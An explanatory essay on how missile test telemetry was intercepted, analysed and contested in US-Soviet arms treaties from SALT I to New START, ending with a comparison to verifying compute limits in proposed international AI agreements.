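# Missile telemetry encryption in SALT and START, and what it implies for verifying AI compute

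## What is missile telemetry, and why did arms treaties come to depend on it?

Missile telemetry is the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union listened to each other's tests, and from 1979 their nuclear arms treaties included rules about the signals. SALT II (1979) banned encrypting the signals in some cases. START (1991) required both states to broadcast them openly and hand over recordings. New START (2010) kept an exchange, but for at most five launches a year. It expired in February 2026. By then, some researchers had begun to treat nuclear arms control as a precedent for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI).

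### Measuring a missile in flight

Missile telemetry is the data a missile sends back by radio during a flight test. In a test, the missile carries a dummy payload instead of a nuclear warhead. It burns its stages one after another, drops each as it empties, and sends the payload towards an empty stretch of land or sea. When the United States first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) to its full range, in November 1958, the flight covered 5,500 nautical miles (about 10,000 kilometres). Designers can recover little of use afterwards, because the stages break up along the route and the payload hits the surface at great speed. A missile that fails may explode in the air, and failed flights are the ones designers most need to understand. They therefore fit the missile with sensors and a transmitter to collect readings during the flight. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During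 the Cold War*, a history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), lists speed, location and engine status among the measurements, and notes that "telemetry" literally means remote measuring (Bernard, 2016).

When a state tests a missile, a transmitter strong enough to reach that state's own ground stations also reaches anyone else with a good antenna and a clear line of sight. The monitoring side, the state that wants to check what the missile can do, usually has to wait for the missile to rise into view, because the curve of the Earth hides the start of the flight from distant receivers. The Space Review describes the American ground stations, aircraft and satellites that gathered faint signals from the testing side as Soviet missiles rose above the horizon.

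Many Soviet test ranges lay well inside the country, but the ICBMs came down on the Kamchatka peninsula in the far east, close enough to monitor from the Alaskan island of Shemya. Bernard recounts that the NSA installed antennas and receivers there in 1967 to collect the missiles' signals. US Navy aircraft had flown from the island since 1961 to watch missiles arrive, and two converted ships sailed into the Pacific several times a year when the Americans expected a test. Analysts studied the tapes to learn how far a missile could fly, how accurate it was and how much it could lift. For instance, they could estimate a missile's mass from a record of its acceleration.

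### What a missile delivers

Most of a long-range missile's weight at launch is fuel, but the part that matters to the other side's military planners is at the tip. A reentry vehicle is the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. By the 1970s, both the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles that carried several reentry vehicles, each aimed at a different target. The dispensing mechanism is the final manoeuvring part of such a missile. After the main engines burn out, it steers onto one course, releases a reentry vehicle, then steers onto another course and releases the next. A missile may also carry penetration aids, which are decoys and similar devices that help the warheads get past defences.

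The text of SALT II, in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, defines a missile's throw-weight as the combined weight of its reentry vehicles, its dispensing mechanism, and its penetration aids with the devices that release them. Negotiators cared about throw-weight because it limits what a missile could carry in future as well as what it carries today. If a missile has throw-weight to spare, its owner can add warheads later.

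### Four agreements, 1972 to 2026

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began by limiting launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement on offensive arms, which soon became known as SALT I (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*). The Interim Agreement's first article barred both states from starting to build additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*).

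President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it would have capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, and later at 2,250. Within that total, at most 1,200 launchers could be for missiles with several independently aimed reentry vehicles, and at most 820 of those could be for ICBMs. The treaty also limited the missiles themselves. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on the treaty, and the United States never ratified it. Both governments still said they would keep to its terms as long as the other did. President Reagan dropped that policy in May 1986.

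START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was signed on 31 July 1991. It was in force from 1994 to 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *ACA Threat Assessment Brief*. It limited warheads and total throw-weight, and allowed each side at most 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs. New START, which entered into force on 5 February 2011, was simpler and did not limit throw-weight. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives its central limit as 1,550 deployed warheads, counting the actual warheads on deployed missiles and one for each deployed heavy bomber.

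New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no bilateral limit on offensive strategic arms for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

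### From counting launchers to weighing payloads

Each side could check SALT I with the means it had, because missile silos are large and fixed, and analysts can count them in satellite photographs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that the two sides used imaging satellites instead of inspectors on the ground. Such satellites are part of what the treaties call national technical means, which are the satellites, radars, ships, aircraft and listening stations that a state uses to check a treaty from outside the other's territory. Neither state needed a treaty to run them, since they also supplied ordinary military intelligence. The treaties never listed what the term covered, and Bernard suspects that the negotiators left it vague on purpose.

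A limit on launchers, however, does little to restrict the missiles they fire. The Interim Agreement, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), expressly allowed both states to modernise and replace their missiles. A state could keep the permitted number of silos and replace single-warhead missiles with ones that carried several warheads.

The SALT II negotiators tried to close that gap by limiting the characteristics of the missiles. According to the National Academies text, neither side could develop an ICBM with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest already in service. Each could test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM, and a missile counted as new if, among other things, its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from that of existing types by more than five percent. If an existing missile had a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms, for example, a successor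 with a throw-weight of 4,250 kilograms would count as new, but the extra 250 kilograms would be hidden under the nose cone.

Other clauses limited the number of reentry vehicles. Each existing type of ICBM could carry no more than the largest number it had flown with by 1 May 1979. That was ten for the Soviet RS-20 (which the Americans called the SS-18), six for the RS-18 (SS-19) and seven for the American Minuteman III, although the United States had never deployed the Minuteman III with more than three and promised to stay at three. Neither side could fit an existing multiple-warhead ICBM with reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest ones it had already carried in tests, which made it harder to add more.

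A satellite photograph cannot show how much a missile's payload weighs or how many reentry vehicles it carries, since a missile with six and one with ten can stand in silos that look the same from above. A flight test can reveal both, because the missile has to lift its real load, or a dummy of similar weight, and go through the motions of releasing it. According to the Federation of American Scientists account, some of the characteristics that SALT II limited become apparent only during testing, so monitoring tests, including collecting their telemetry, became an important part of verification.

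The counting rules made the tests matter even more. Once either side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, and every launcher of a type that had fired such a missile counted as a launcher of those missiles. A single test flight could therefore change how a whole class of silos counted. START later used a similar rule to assign warheads to each new type of missile, starting from the largest number of reentry vehicles the type had carried in tests.

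SALT II's drafters also foresaw that a state might rehearse in secret, for example by practising the release of twelve reentry vehicles but letting go of only ten. The treaty therefore limited the number of release manoeuvres a missile could make during a test, whether or not it released anything. Radar could track objects as they separated, but telemetry could show what the dispensing mechanism was doing even when nothing left it. Bernard stresses that no single kind of sensor could reveal everything about a missile.

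### Concealment, and how much certainty was enough

Either side could cheat by hiding things from the other's national technical means. To address this, each party agreed in Article V of SALT I to use its own national technical means to check compliance and not to interfere with the other's. Each also agreed not to use deliberate concealment measures that impeded verification by those means, with an exception for existing construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices.

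The article did not mention telemetry, and the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) points out that it also did not specify which activities would impede verification. The omission mattered little in 1972, because counting silos did not require a missile's radio signals. The article banned only concealment that impeded verification of the agreement itself, so its scope depended on what the agreement limited. Once treaties limited missiles' weight and number of reentry vehicles, an encrypted test could plausibly fall within such a ban. SALT II named telemetry but let the testing side judge which data the other side needed. START removed most of that discretion by forbidding encryption in almost all tests.

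How much data a monitoring side needs also depends on how sure it wants to be, since no treaty allows certainty. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence that they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and asked for "effective" verification, which meant detecting lesser violations as well. It believed that the Soviet Union might break provisions even where it gained no military advantage, and that letting such violations pass would harm the United States politically.

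The standards of "adequate" and "effective" verification could look much alike when an official had to defend a treaty in the Senate. Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser and negotiator, testified in 1988 that the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence". The distinction mattered more for telemetry. An official who wanted only adequate verification could tolerate some encrypted tests so long as other sensors caught any dangerous change in the missile, while one who wanted effective verification had reason to object to the encryption itself.

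Verifying a treaty requires a narrower range of information than an intelligence service would like to have, as the Congressional Research Service notes about monitoring in general. This was a further difficulty with telemetry, because the readings that help a rival estimate a missile's throw-weight are sent alongside others about its engines and guidance, which no treaty limited and which the testing side had good reason to protect.

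### The same problem in a data centre

Proposals for international limits on AI face a comparable difficulty. AI compute means the specialised chips, and the processing done on them, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training creates or improves a model: the chips work through large amounts of data and adjust the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of a trained model, for example to answer people's questions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²², while people went on using existing AI. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a count of chips, like a count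 of silos, does not show what they are for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that it is a large leap from locating a data centre to determining how its owner uses it. Monitors would need technical data from inside or close to the machines, such as their power use or the traffic between chips, but the same buildings hold models, algorithms and user data that companies and governments guard closely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which names START among the possible models for AI agreements, proposes recording fingerprints of all the traffic in and out of a data centre. The owner could later be asked to prove what the chips had been doing, and the proof would be checked against those fingerprints. The history of telemetry may help show whether rival states would accept even that much exposure.

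## What could a rival learn from a missile's test signals?

A missile's engineers read its telemetry using two lists. One shows which channel carries which measurement, and the other gives the factors for converting a line on a chart into a pressure, temperature or flow rate. A rival who records the same broadcast has neither list. David Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis* (1964), a secret article that the CIA later released, describes the lack of these lists as one of two very serious handicaps for Americans studying Soviet tests. The other was that a listening post usually caught only the part of the flight above its horizon. Analysts could do little about the horizon, but they found ways to reconstruct much of the information in the lists.

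### Warning and collection

An ICBM takes about half an hour to reach its target, so the monitoring side needed its receivers, ships and aircraft ready before the launch. In 1964 the US Defense Department set up a centre at the NSA to warn of launches. The National Security Archive's *Intelligence Center Tracks Missile Launches Worldwide 24/7* quotes the founding directive, which required staff to watch foreign missile activity around the clock, alert the military's intelligence collectors, and report on each event for up to 72 hours afterwards. The centre recorded 48 Soviet launches of ICBMs and submarine missiles in 1964 and 108 in 1978, according to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*.

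In *The PONY EXPRESS*, Mark Borgerson recalls missions in the early 1970s on small American warships that waited where the missiles came down. An alert usually began with news that the Soviet range ships had left port. It might come from a patrol aircraft or from a rise in radio traffic around the launch site. The Soviet Union also announced most of its tests and asked other ships to avoid the impact area. On station, the Soviet ships formed a long cross with its main axis along the missile's path, and the American captain steered for the middle of it.

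The final warning gave the operators 15 to 20 minutes' notice. According to the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association's *Launch and Telemetry Intercept*, they started their recorders when they judged the missile to be about ten minutes away. A tape ran for only about 15 minutes, so anyone who started too early might have to change reels during reentry. When the reentry vehicle hit the atmosphere, the air around it became a hot plasma that blocked the signal for a minute or two. The operators didn't touch the dials until the signal returned, because some of the most interesting readings came at the very end.

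These ships were still needed after satellites began intercepting telemetry. The first American satellites designed for the task, launched from 1963, flew in low orbits and spent little time over their targets. The CIA's RHYOLITE satellites of the 1970s flew much higher and could collect signals nearly all the time, even from a missile still on its launch pad. But according to the naval veterans' account, RHYOLITE was poor at collecting signals from reentries in the mid-Pacific. Ground stations in Turkey and, until the revolution of 1979, Iran picked up signals early in a missile's flight, so a full record could require combining their tapes with those from Shemya or the ships.

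### Sorting the channels

On Shemya, the NSA's HARDBALL system picked up missile signals with four large horn antennas on a rooftop. Operators checked their tuning on oscilloscopes, then recorded the signals on magnetic tape for the NSA to process. According to Bernard, analysts next had to establish that a signal was telemetry, tie it to a particular test, and judge what the test was for. They then had to match each channel to a measurement, and work out what kind of instrument had made it and how the transmitter had coded the result.

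A missile samples its sensors in turn and sends the readings as a train of pulses, so it doesn't need a separate transmitter for each sensor. The cycle repeats many times a second. The first Soviet missile telemetry that the Americans recorded, on 20 June 1956, had 16 channels, and another signal a month later had 48, according to Bernard's longer history, *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (2004). Soviet engineers had based both systems on German wartime equipment, which the United States had also captured. They designed their later systems themselves, so American analysts had to work out the formats from scratch.

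To separate the channels, an analyst has to find where each cycle begins. Station HYPO's *SIGINT Data Processing and Exploitation*, which reproduces a declassified NSA text, compares this with tuning an old television, where the viewer had to select a channel and then adjust the hold until the picture stopped rolling. If the timing was slightly off, fuel pump readings would drift into the place where the analyst expected a temperature. From the early 1980s, an NSA computer system called RISSMAN processed the tapes every day, often around the clock.

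This produced a set of lines without labels. To label them, Brandwein started from the basic measurements that rocket engineers everywhere need, such as the missile's acceleration and the pressure in the engine's thrust chamber. If pumps feed the engine with liquid fuel, engineers will probably also measure the pressure on either side of each pump and the speed of the turbine that drives the pumps. The analysts knew what such readings looked like on American missiles and searched the Soviet traces for similar patterns.

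They then tested each guess against physics. Acceleration under constant thrust follows a particular curve, so a trace that fitted the curve was probably acceleration. Thrust depends on chamber pressure, so another trace that had small bumps at the same moments as the acceleration but did not follow the curve was a fair candidate for the pressure. Engine shutdown was especially useful because the pressures in the fuel lines fell to zero in well under a second, while the heavy turbine took four to eight seconds to coast to a stop.

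### From lines to physical units

Even when analysts knew which measurement a trace recorded, they still needed to find its scale. The accelerometer was simple to calibrate if they had its reading from the launch pad, which is exactly one g, the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface. In 1964 the Americans seldom had that reading, because the pad was below their horizon and the signal reached them only when unusual atmospheric conditions carried it along the ground. RHYOLITE's view of the pad should have made this calibration much easier. Without a launch-pad reading, analysts had to reconstruct the missile's acceleration from its path, its staging times and estimates of drag.

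Some readings unintentionally revealed the missile's size. Liquid sloshes in a tank at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration. An analyst who knows the acceleration can therefore calculate the diameter, provided the liquid is deep enough that the shape of the tank's bottom doesn't matter. The pipe that carries propellant from the upper tank past the lower one is roughly as long as the lower tank. It vibrates somewhat like an organ pipe, at a lower pitch the longer it is, so the pitch indicates roughly how long that tank is. Level sensors helped to identify the propellants. If the level fell twice as fast in one tank as in another of the same diameter, the engine was burning two volumes of one liquid to one of the other, a ratio that suited nitric acid better than liquid oxygen.

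### Weighing a missile by its acceleration

Brandwein considered acceleration the most useful measurement of all. The engine pushes with a nearly constant force while the missile grows lighter, so the acceleration climbs, slowly at first and then steeply. Suppose a stage starts with a mass *m* (including everything it carries) and burns propellant at a steady rate *f*. After *t* seconds its mass is *m* − *ft*. The thrust is the propellant flow multiplied by the exhaust speed *v*, and dividing thrust by mass gives the acceleration *a*:

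*a* = *fv* / (*m* − *ft*) = *v* / (*m*/*f* − *t*)

If the stage could go on burning until nothing was left, its acceleration would become infinite at the moment *t* = *m*/*f*. No real missile can burn away all its mass, but an analyst can extend the acceleration curve to that moment on paper. In Brandwein's illustration, a second stage ignites 105 seconds into the record and shuts down at 250 seconds, and the extended curve reaches infinity at 308 seconds. The stage burns for 145 seconds, and the mass left at shutdown would take another 58 seconds to burn at the same rate. The remaining mass is therefore 58/145, or 40 percent, of the mass of propellant burned. This is an upper limit for the payload, because the remaining mass includes the empty stage.

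To convert a ratio into kilograms, analysts need to know the thrust. In an invented example, they know that a missile's last stage burns 200 kilograms of propellant a second and expels it at 2,500 metres per second. Its thrust is 200 × 2,500 = 500,000 newtons, or 500 kilonewtons. In one test, the accelerometer reads 50 m/s² just before the engine stops, so the missile's mass at that moment is 500,000 ÷ 50 = 10,000 kilograms. In the next test, it reads 45.5 m/s², which implies a mass of about 11,000 kilograms. The second missile seems to have carried about 1,000 kilograms more.

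The calculation assumes that the engine performed identically in both tests and pushed straight along the missile's axis, that the missile was high enough for air resistance not to matter, and that the analysts calibrated the accelerometer correctly. The accelerometer must also be the usual kind, which measures the push of the engine but not the pull of gravity. Billig's *Tactical Missile Design Concepts* derives thrust from the momentum of the exhaust gases, but thrust also depends on their pressure, so the calculation needs an effective exhaust speed that accounts for both. The empty stage and any leftover propellant must also weigh the same in each test. If the second engine stopped with five seconds' worth of propellant still in its tanks, that propellant alone would explain the extra 1,000 kilograms. An analyst could check this against readings of the tank levels.

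Analysts can compare the weights in two tests more reliably than they can estimate either weight. If the thrust was the same in both tests, the second missile was about ten percent heavier at burnout, even if analysts don't know what the thrust was. Throw-weight is harder to estimate. Suppose analysts calculate that the first missile weighed 10,000 kilograms at burnout, of which the empty stage was 6,000 and the throw-weight 4,000. If the real thrust was two percent higher than they thought, the missile weighed 10,200 kilograms and the throw-weight was 4,200. This five percent error is as large as the whole margin that SALT II allowed before a missile counted as a new type.

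Mistakes could also spread from one step of the analysis to the next, as Brandwein warned. The Soviet SS-8 is an example. The Americans recognised it as a new missile at its first test launch, on 2 February 1961, and for a time thought it might be very large. In a later intelligence estimate, published by the State Department, they judged its payload to be about the same as that of the existing SS-7. In *The SS-8 Controversy*, Brandwein wrote that presuppositions had hindered the analysis.

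### Counting the releases

The same relation between thrust and mass helps an analyst count reentry vehicles. The dispensing mechanism steers with small thrusters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the mechanism and its load weigh 2,000 kilograms and the thrusters push with 1,000 newtons, which gives an acceleration of 0.50 m/s². After the mechanism releases a 200-kilogram reentry vehicle, the same thrust accelerates the remaining 1,800 kilograms at 0.56 m/s², and after a second release the figure is 0.63 m/s². Each release therefore appears as a step up in the recorded acceleration. Between the steps, the analyst can look for the turns and thruster firings that put the mechanism on course for its next target.

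If testers only rehearse a release, the telemetry shows the turns and firings but no drop in mass. Telemetry could therefore help enforce SALT II's limit on release manoeuvres. By 1964, analysts had noticed a related effect in which the whole missile's vibration frequency jumped when the nose cone separated, because the missile had become shorter and lighter. Brandwein reported that they had so far learned little from it.

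The steps in the example are about a thousandth of the acceleration at burnout, so a weak signal or a few lost readings could hide them. In late 1990, *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START*, a memorandum from the NRO, the American spy satellite agency, described the collection of Soviet telemetry as "adequate but not robust". The NRO wanted the Soviet Union to keep transmitting with at least the same power so that its satellites could receive the data with few errors. According to the State Department's *Annex 2 to the Telemetry Protocol*, START later required an acceleration profile that normally ran to the last procedure for dispensing reentry vehicles.

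### Treaty checks and military intelligence

The analysts in Bernard's history wanted to know a missile's range, accuracy and lifting power, as well as what its engines burned, how its guidance and reentry systems worked, how reliable it was, and what problems its designers were having. To check compliance with SALT II, they needed only the throw-weight, the number of releases, and enough about the missile's size, weight and propulsion to tell whether it was a new type.

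Accuracy, reliability and the design of the reentry vehicle mainly interest military planners. Accuracy determines whether a missile can destroy a hardened silo, and reliability determines how many missiles an attacker must fire to be confident of hitting it. A defender would want to know how the reentry vehicle behaves in the atmosphere. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) reports that Soviet negotiators cited accuracy as an example of data they should be free to encrypt, because they said it had nothing to do with verification. An American official said that losing this data was not a major concern, because the United States had a secret way of measuring accuracy without telemetry. Analysts had been less confident in an early *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department, where they called their data on Soviet accuracy "far from exact" and relied heavily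 on comparison with American missiles.

Many channels carried evidence of both treaty compliance and missile performance. Fuel flow helps establish throw-weight, but it also reveals how efficient the engine is and whether it runs smoothly from one test to the next. Data from the last seconds of powered flight show the missile's mass at burnout and how small steering engines trim its final speed, on which its accuracy depends. Data from the dispensing mechanism let an analyst count releases and see how precisely the mechanism aims each one. A side that wanted to prove its compliance could not easily separate that evidence from the performance details.

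Throw-weight itself had military value. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts an argument from the mid-1970s that the Soviet Union was ahead in "residual potential", the combined throw-weight of each side's remaining launchers. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on START noted that the treaty eventually capped total throw-weight at 3,600 tonnes. Throw-weight was thus both the figure the monitoring side most needed for verification and one its strategists used to compare the two arsenals.

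A rival could also gain engineering knowledge from the signals. According to The Space Review, William Pickering, who directed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reportedly said that intercepted Soviet data saved the American space programme several hundred million dollars. Those signals came from spacecraft, and the details in Bernard's history remain classified, so the figure is hard to judge. Still, it suggests why a state might object to having its signals intercepted even if it had no violation to hide.

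### What encryption takes away, and what is left

The monitoring side can still detect an encrypted signal, record it and note when it starts and stops, but it cannot read the measurements. Robinson's sources said that the Soviet Union was using a one-time code, whose key is never reused, and that this made the telemetry "all but impossible" to decipher. An ICBM test involved about 50 channels. One official asked how the Americans could be sure, if the Soviet Union encrypted only some of them, that those channels had no bearing on the treaty. Without the fuel-flow data, for instance, the Americans would struggle to work out the missile's range, throw-weight and launch-weight.

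Partial encryption could also make the open channels harder to understand. Brandwein's analysts identified chamber pressure by comparing it with acceleration, and checked other readings against each other similarly. If the testing side encrypted one of two related readings, analysts would be less sure what the other meant.

Radar could make up for some of this. The United States used a radar in Turkey, installed in 1955, to watch for launches from the Kapustin Yar range, and from 1982 it tracked missile tests with COBRA JUDY, a precision radar on a ship. Radar operators can follow a missile's path and count the objects that separate from it, although decoys may confuse the count. They can also estimate the missile's acceleration from changes in its speed, allowing for gravity and air resistance, and so recover the curve that gives the mass ratio. But a radar track does not include the thrust,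 which is needed to convert the ratio into a weight in kilograms. The horizon also limits radar, as it does a ground-based antenna.

The American aircraft that flew from Shemya carried cameras and telescopes that could record a missile's arrival, but these needed a clear view and could not show what was happening inside the missile. Infrared sensors on satellites detect exhaust heat from above, so the horizon matters less, but the bright plume disappears when the main engines stop, before most of the dispensing begins. A single satellite also measures the plume's direction but not its distance. Yeddanapudi and Bar-Shalom (1997) studied this problem for shorter-range missiles in *Trajectory prediction for ballistic missiles based on boost-phase LOS measurements*. They had to estimate the launch time and rely on inaccurate assumptions about how the thrust varied, and the directions alone constrained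 the path poorly.

The Americans even tried to collect the wreckage. After an impact, sailors on Borgerson's ships searched for debris with long-handled nets, competing with a Soviet helicopter. Borgerson only ever saw them recover charred Styrofoam.

These substitutes worked best when the monitoring side already knew the engine. If the Soviet Union had previously flown it with readable telemetry, analysts could combine the thrust from the old test with a radar track of the new one to estimate how much the payload had changed. They had no earlier thrust figure for a new engine that had flown only with encrypted telemetry. This was a serious gap because new missiles were the most important ones to detect under SALT II's limits on modernisation.

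## How did encrypted test signals become a dispute between 1972 and 1979?

In July 1972, two months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements, a CIA analyst heard that the US Air Force planned to begin encrypting the telemetry from its missile tests by 1974. The analyst feared that this would break one of the new agreements.

### The American plan

The analyst was David Brandwein, who had explained in 1964 how to read Soviet telemetry. He was worried about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the agreement on missile defences that the two leaders had signed alongside the Interim Agreement. Both agreements banned concealment that impeded verification. Brandwein sent a message asking whether the Air Force really had such a plan and which directive it was based on. The reply cited an Air Force regulation that would require testers, from 1974, to encrypt any telemetry that became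 classified once engineers had processed it.

In *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein*, Brandwein (1972) told Carl Duckett, the CIA's head of science and technology, that he was "really worried" and wanted the Air Force to change course. He suggested that Duckett speak to John Foster, the Pentagon official who had initiated the order. He said Duckett could also take the matter to the Verification Panel, which handled SALT questions at the White House, or ask a colleague to raise it in the group that dealt with SALT monitoring.

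Brandwein's legal argument was open to doubt, because neither agreement limited what an ICBM carried. William Harris of the Rand Corporation, a research institute, described the general problem a few years later in a top-secret draft for the US arms control agency. Harris argued in *Breakout* that a state could read the agreements as permission to conceal almost everything they did not limit, including the accuracy of its warheads.

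Brandwein probably also had a practical concern, although he did not mention it in the note. His analysts depended on Soviet telemetry, and the United States could hardly object to Soviet encryption if it encrypted its own tests.

The released correspondence does not show how Duckett responded, and it is unclear whether the Air Force carried out the plan. But by 1977, President Carter's advisers were ready to propose a ban on encryption that would have applied to American tests too. They evidently thought reading Soviet telemetry mattered more to the United States than hiding its own.

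### Encryption on the Soviet side

In 1974, the United States first intercepted evidence that the Soviet Union could encrypt telemetry, according to Johnson (1998), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a formerly top-secret history written for the NSA. Soviet testers encrypted telemetry on some missile programmes but not others, and Johnson wrote that the practice hindered SALT verification. Censors have removed the name of the missile whose telemetry was encrypted most heavily.

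The United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, the confidential US-Soviet body that handled compliance questions under the SALT agreements. Robinson, who reported the complaint in 1979 without giving its date, wrote that the American position was that neither side could do more to conceal its strategic weapons than it had been doing when it signed SALT I. The Air Force's plan for 1974 would also have violated that standard. Robinson wrote that the Soviet Union stopped encrypting after the complaint and did not resume until the tests that caused the later dispute. The only evidence for this pause is what unnamed officials told him. If they were right, a private complaint worked for a while even though its legal basis was weak.

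The Americans had a chance to write a clearer rule in SALT II. In July 1977, a committee of Carter's most senior advisers decided to seek a ban on every form of telemetry denial. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* lists both encryption and encapsulation, which means recording the measurements on board for later recovery instead of broadcasting them. At the same meeting, they agreed to propose a strict definition of a new type of ICBM, under which changes to the payload or guidance system could make a missile count as new. That definition would be very hard to check without readable telemetry.

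Admiral Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, reserved judgment on whether to propose the ban to the Soviet Union at that time. The summary doesn't record why, but he may have shared the NSA's worry about secrecy. Johnson recounts that the NSA opposed letting negotiators discuss specifics, because this would reveal what the United States could intercept. Explaining why they needed a particular measurement would also tell the Soviet Union that American analysts could pick it out of the signal.

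### The test of 29 July 1978

On 12 July 1978, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko in Geneva and proposed tighter limits on new and modernised missiles. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Vance wanted to stop either side from adding reentry vehicles to its existing missiles, and to allow no more than ten on a new ICBM. He also asked each side to specify how many reentry vehicles it had tested on each existing type. Gromyko dismissed Vance's proposal on new types as a ruse to protect American programmes while blocking Soviet ones. The next day, he agreed that limiting reentry vehicles was a sound principle but tied it to American concessions elsewhere.

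Seventeen days after Vance made the proposal, the Soviet Union tested a version of the SS-18, its largest ICBM, with one large warhead and encrypted some of the telemetry. *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (Kaiser, 1979) reported that the encryption covered only the information from the reentry vehicle. This fits Johnson's history, which gives 1978 as the year the Soviet Union began encrypting reentry telemetry. It fits less well with *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (Burt, 1979), which reported that the testers had encoded "much of the missile's telemetry".

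The press also gave very different figures for the number of channels. Kaiser reported that a test involved more than 1,000, while Robinson's officials put the figure at about 50. A journalist who asked the White House about a later test said the Soviet Union had encoded 29 of 31 channels. Some officials may have been counting measurements and others the radio links that carried them, so the last figure doesn't show that the Soviet Union had encrypted nearly all of the missile's measurements.

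Most of the American evidence about throw-weight and releases came from the engines and the dispensing mechanism, so the Americans kept it if the Soviet Union encrypted only the reentry vehicle's data. Johnson nevertheless calls the encryption of reentry telemetry "a direct threat to verification". There is no explanation for this in the unredacted text, but data on the reentry vehicle's weight would have been somewhat relevant to the treaty.

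American officials and journalists inferred several reasons for the encryption. One of Kaiser's sources said that the Soviet Union had been having trouble with that warhead, which would be an ordinary reason to hide the results. Time magazine suggested that the Soviet Union might have wanted to stop the United States from fully monitoring the tests. The Air Force regulation of 1972 suggests another possibility, that the Soviet military was applying its normal secrecy rules to the radio signal. A country that classified its test results on the ground had reason not to broadcast them in readable form.

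### Turner and his critics

Vance raised telemetry again in Moscow, which he visited from 21 to 24 October 1978 (State Department, *July–December 1978*). By then the Americans were asking for less than a complete ban on encryption. *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* (Beecher, 1978) reports that they proposed a written understanding about which test data the two sides could encrypt. The Soviet Union refused. In a *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), Vance wrote that he had told Brezhnev of his disappointment at "backward movement" on two subjects, telemetry and a Soviet suggestion that each existing missile could carry ten reentry vehicles. Together the two positions would have let the Soviet Union put more warheads on its missiles while making the tests harder to monitor.

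After the refusal, Turner called for a ban on encrypting any test data. He had been hesitant in July 1977, but Beecher's sources now described him as the main force behind the idea. Turner argued that without a ban the United States could not be confident that the Soviet Union was complying. He also warned the White House that if Moscow refused, he would be "duty bound" to tell the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify.

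A complete ban would be easier to monitor than any compromise, because the monitoring side would only have to detect that a signal was encrypted. If the treaty allowed some encryption, that side would have to judge whether the encrypted data mattered without being able to read them. Turner also put great faith in technical intelligence. Johnson's history describes him as a director who cut the CIA's covert staff and preferred not to send a spy where a machine could do the job.

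Critics inside the government told Burt that Turner had exaggerated the importance of the test data and so damaged the chances of a treaty. They said he had pressed Carter for a firm position in several conversations, even though other agencies doubted that it was worth taking. Burt didn't report their technical reasons. Officials who defended the treaty the following spring argued that listening devices and satellites could recognise a familiar missile even when part of its telemetry was encrypted, but this argument did not cover new missiles.

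Even officials who thought Turner was wrong had to take his threat seriously. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, so 34 opponents could block it. According to Time, the administration counted 29 senators against it or leaning that way at the end of 1978. It expected about 35 to vote in favour, but at least eight of them were wavering. If the CIA director testified that he could not verify the treaty, the undecided senators would have a respectable reason to vote no.

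### The bargaining in Geneva

Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva on 21 December. The next day, Vance told Gromyko he understood that they had both accepted the principle of banning the denial of telemetry when this impeded verification. He offered the American text as a statement of this principle. Gromyko defended a Soviet text that depended on the word "provided". *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (Vance, 1978) quotes only that word from the text, but it suggests that each side could encrypt provided that it did not impede verification. Gromyko stressed that the wording placed an obligation on the Soviet Union. He said the Standing Consultative Commission could consider any disagreements about compliance.

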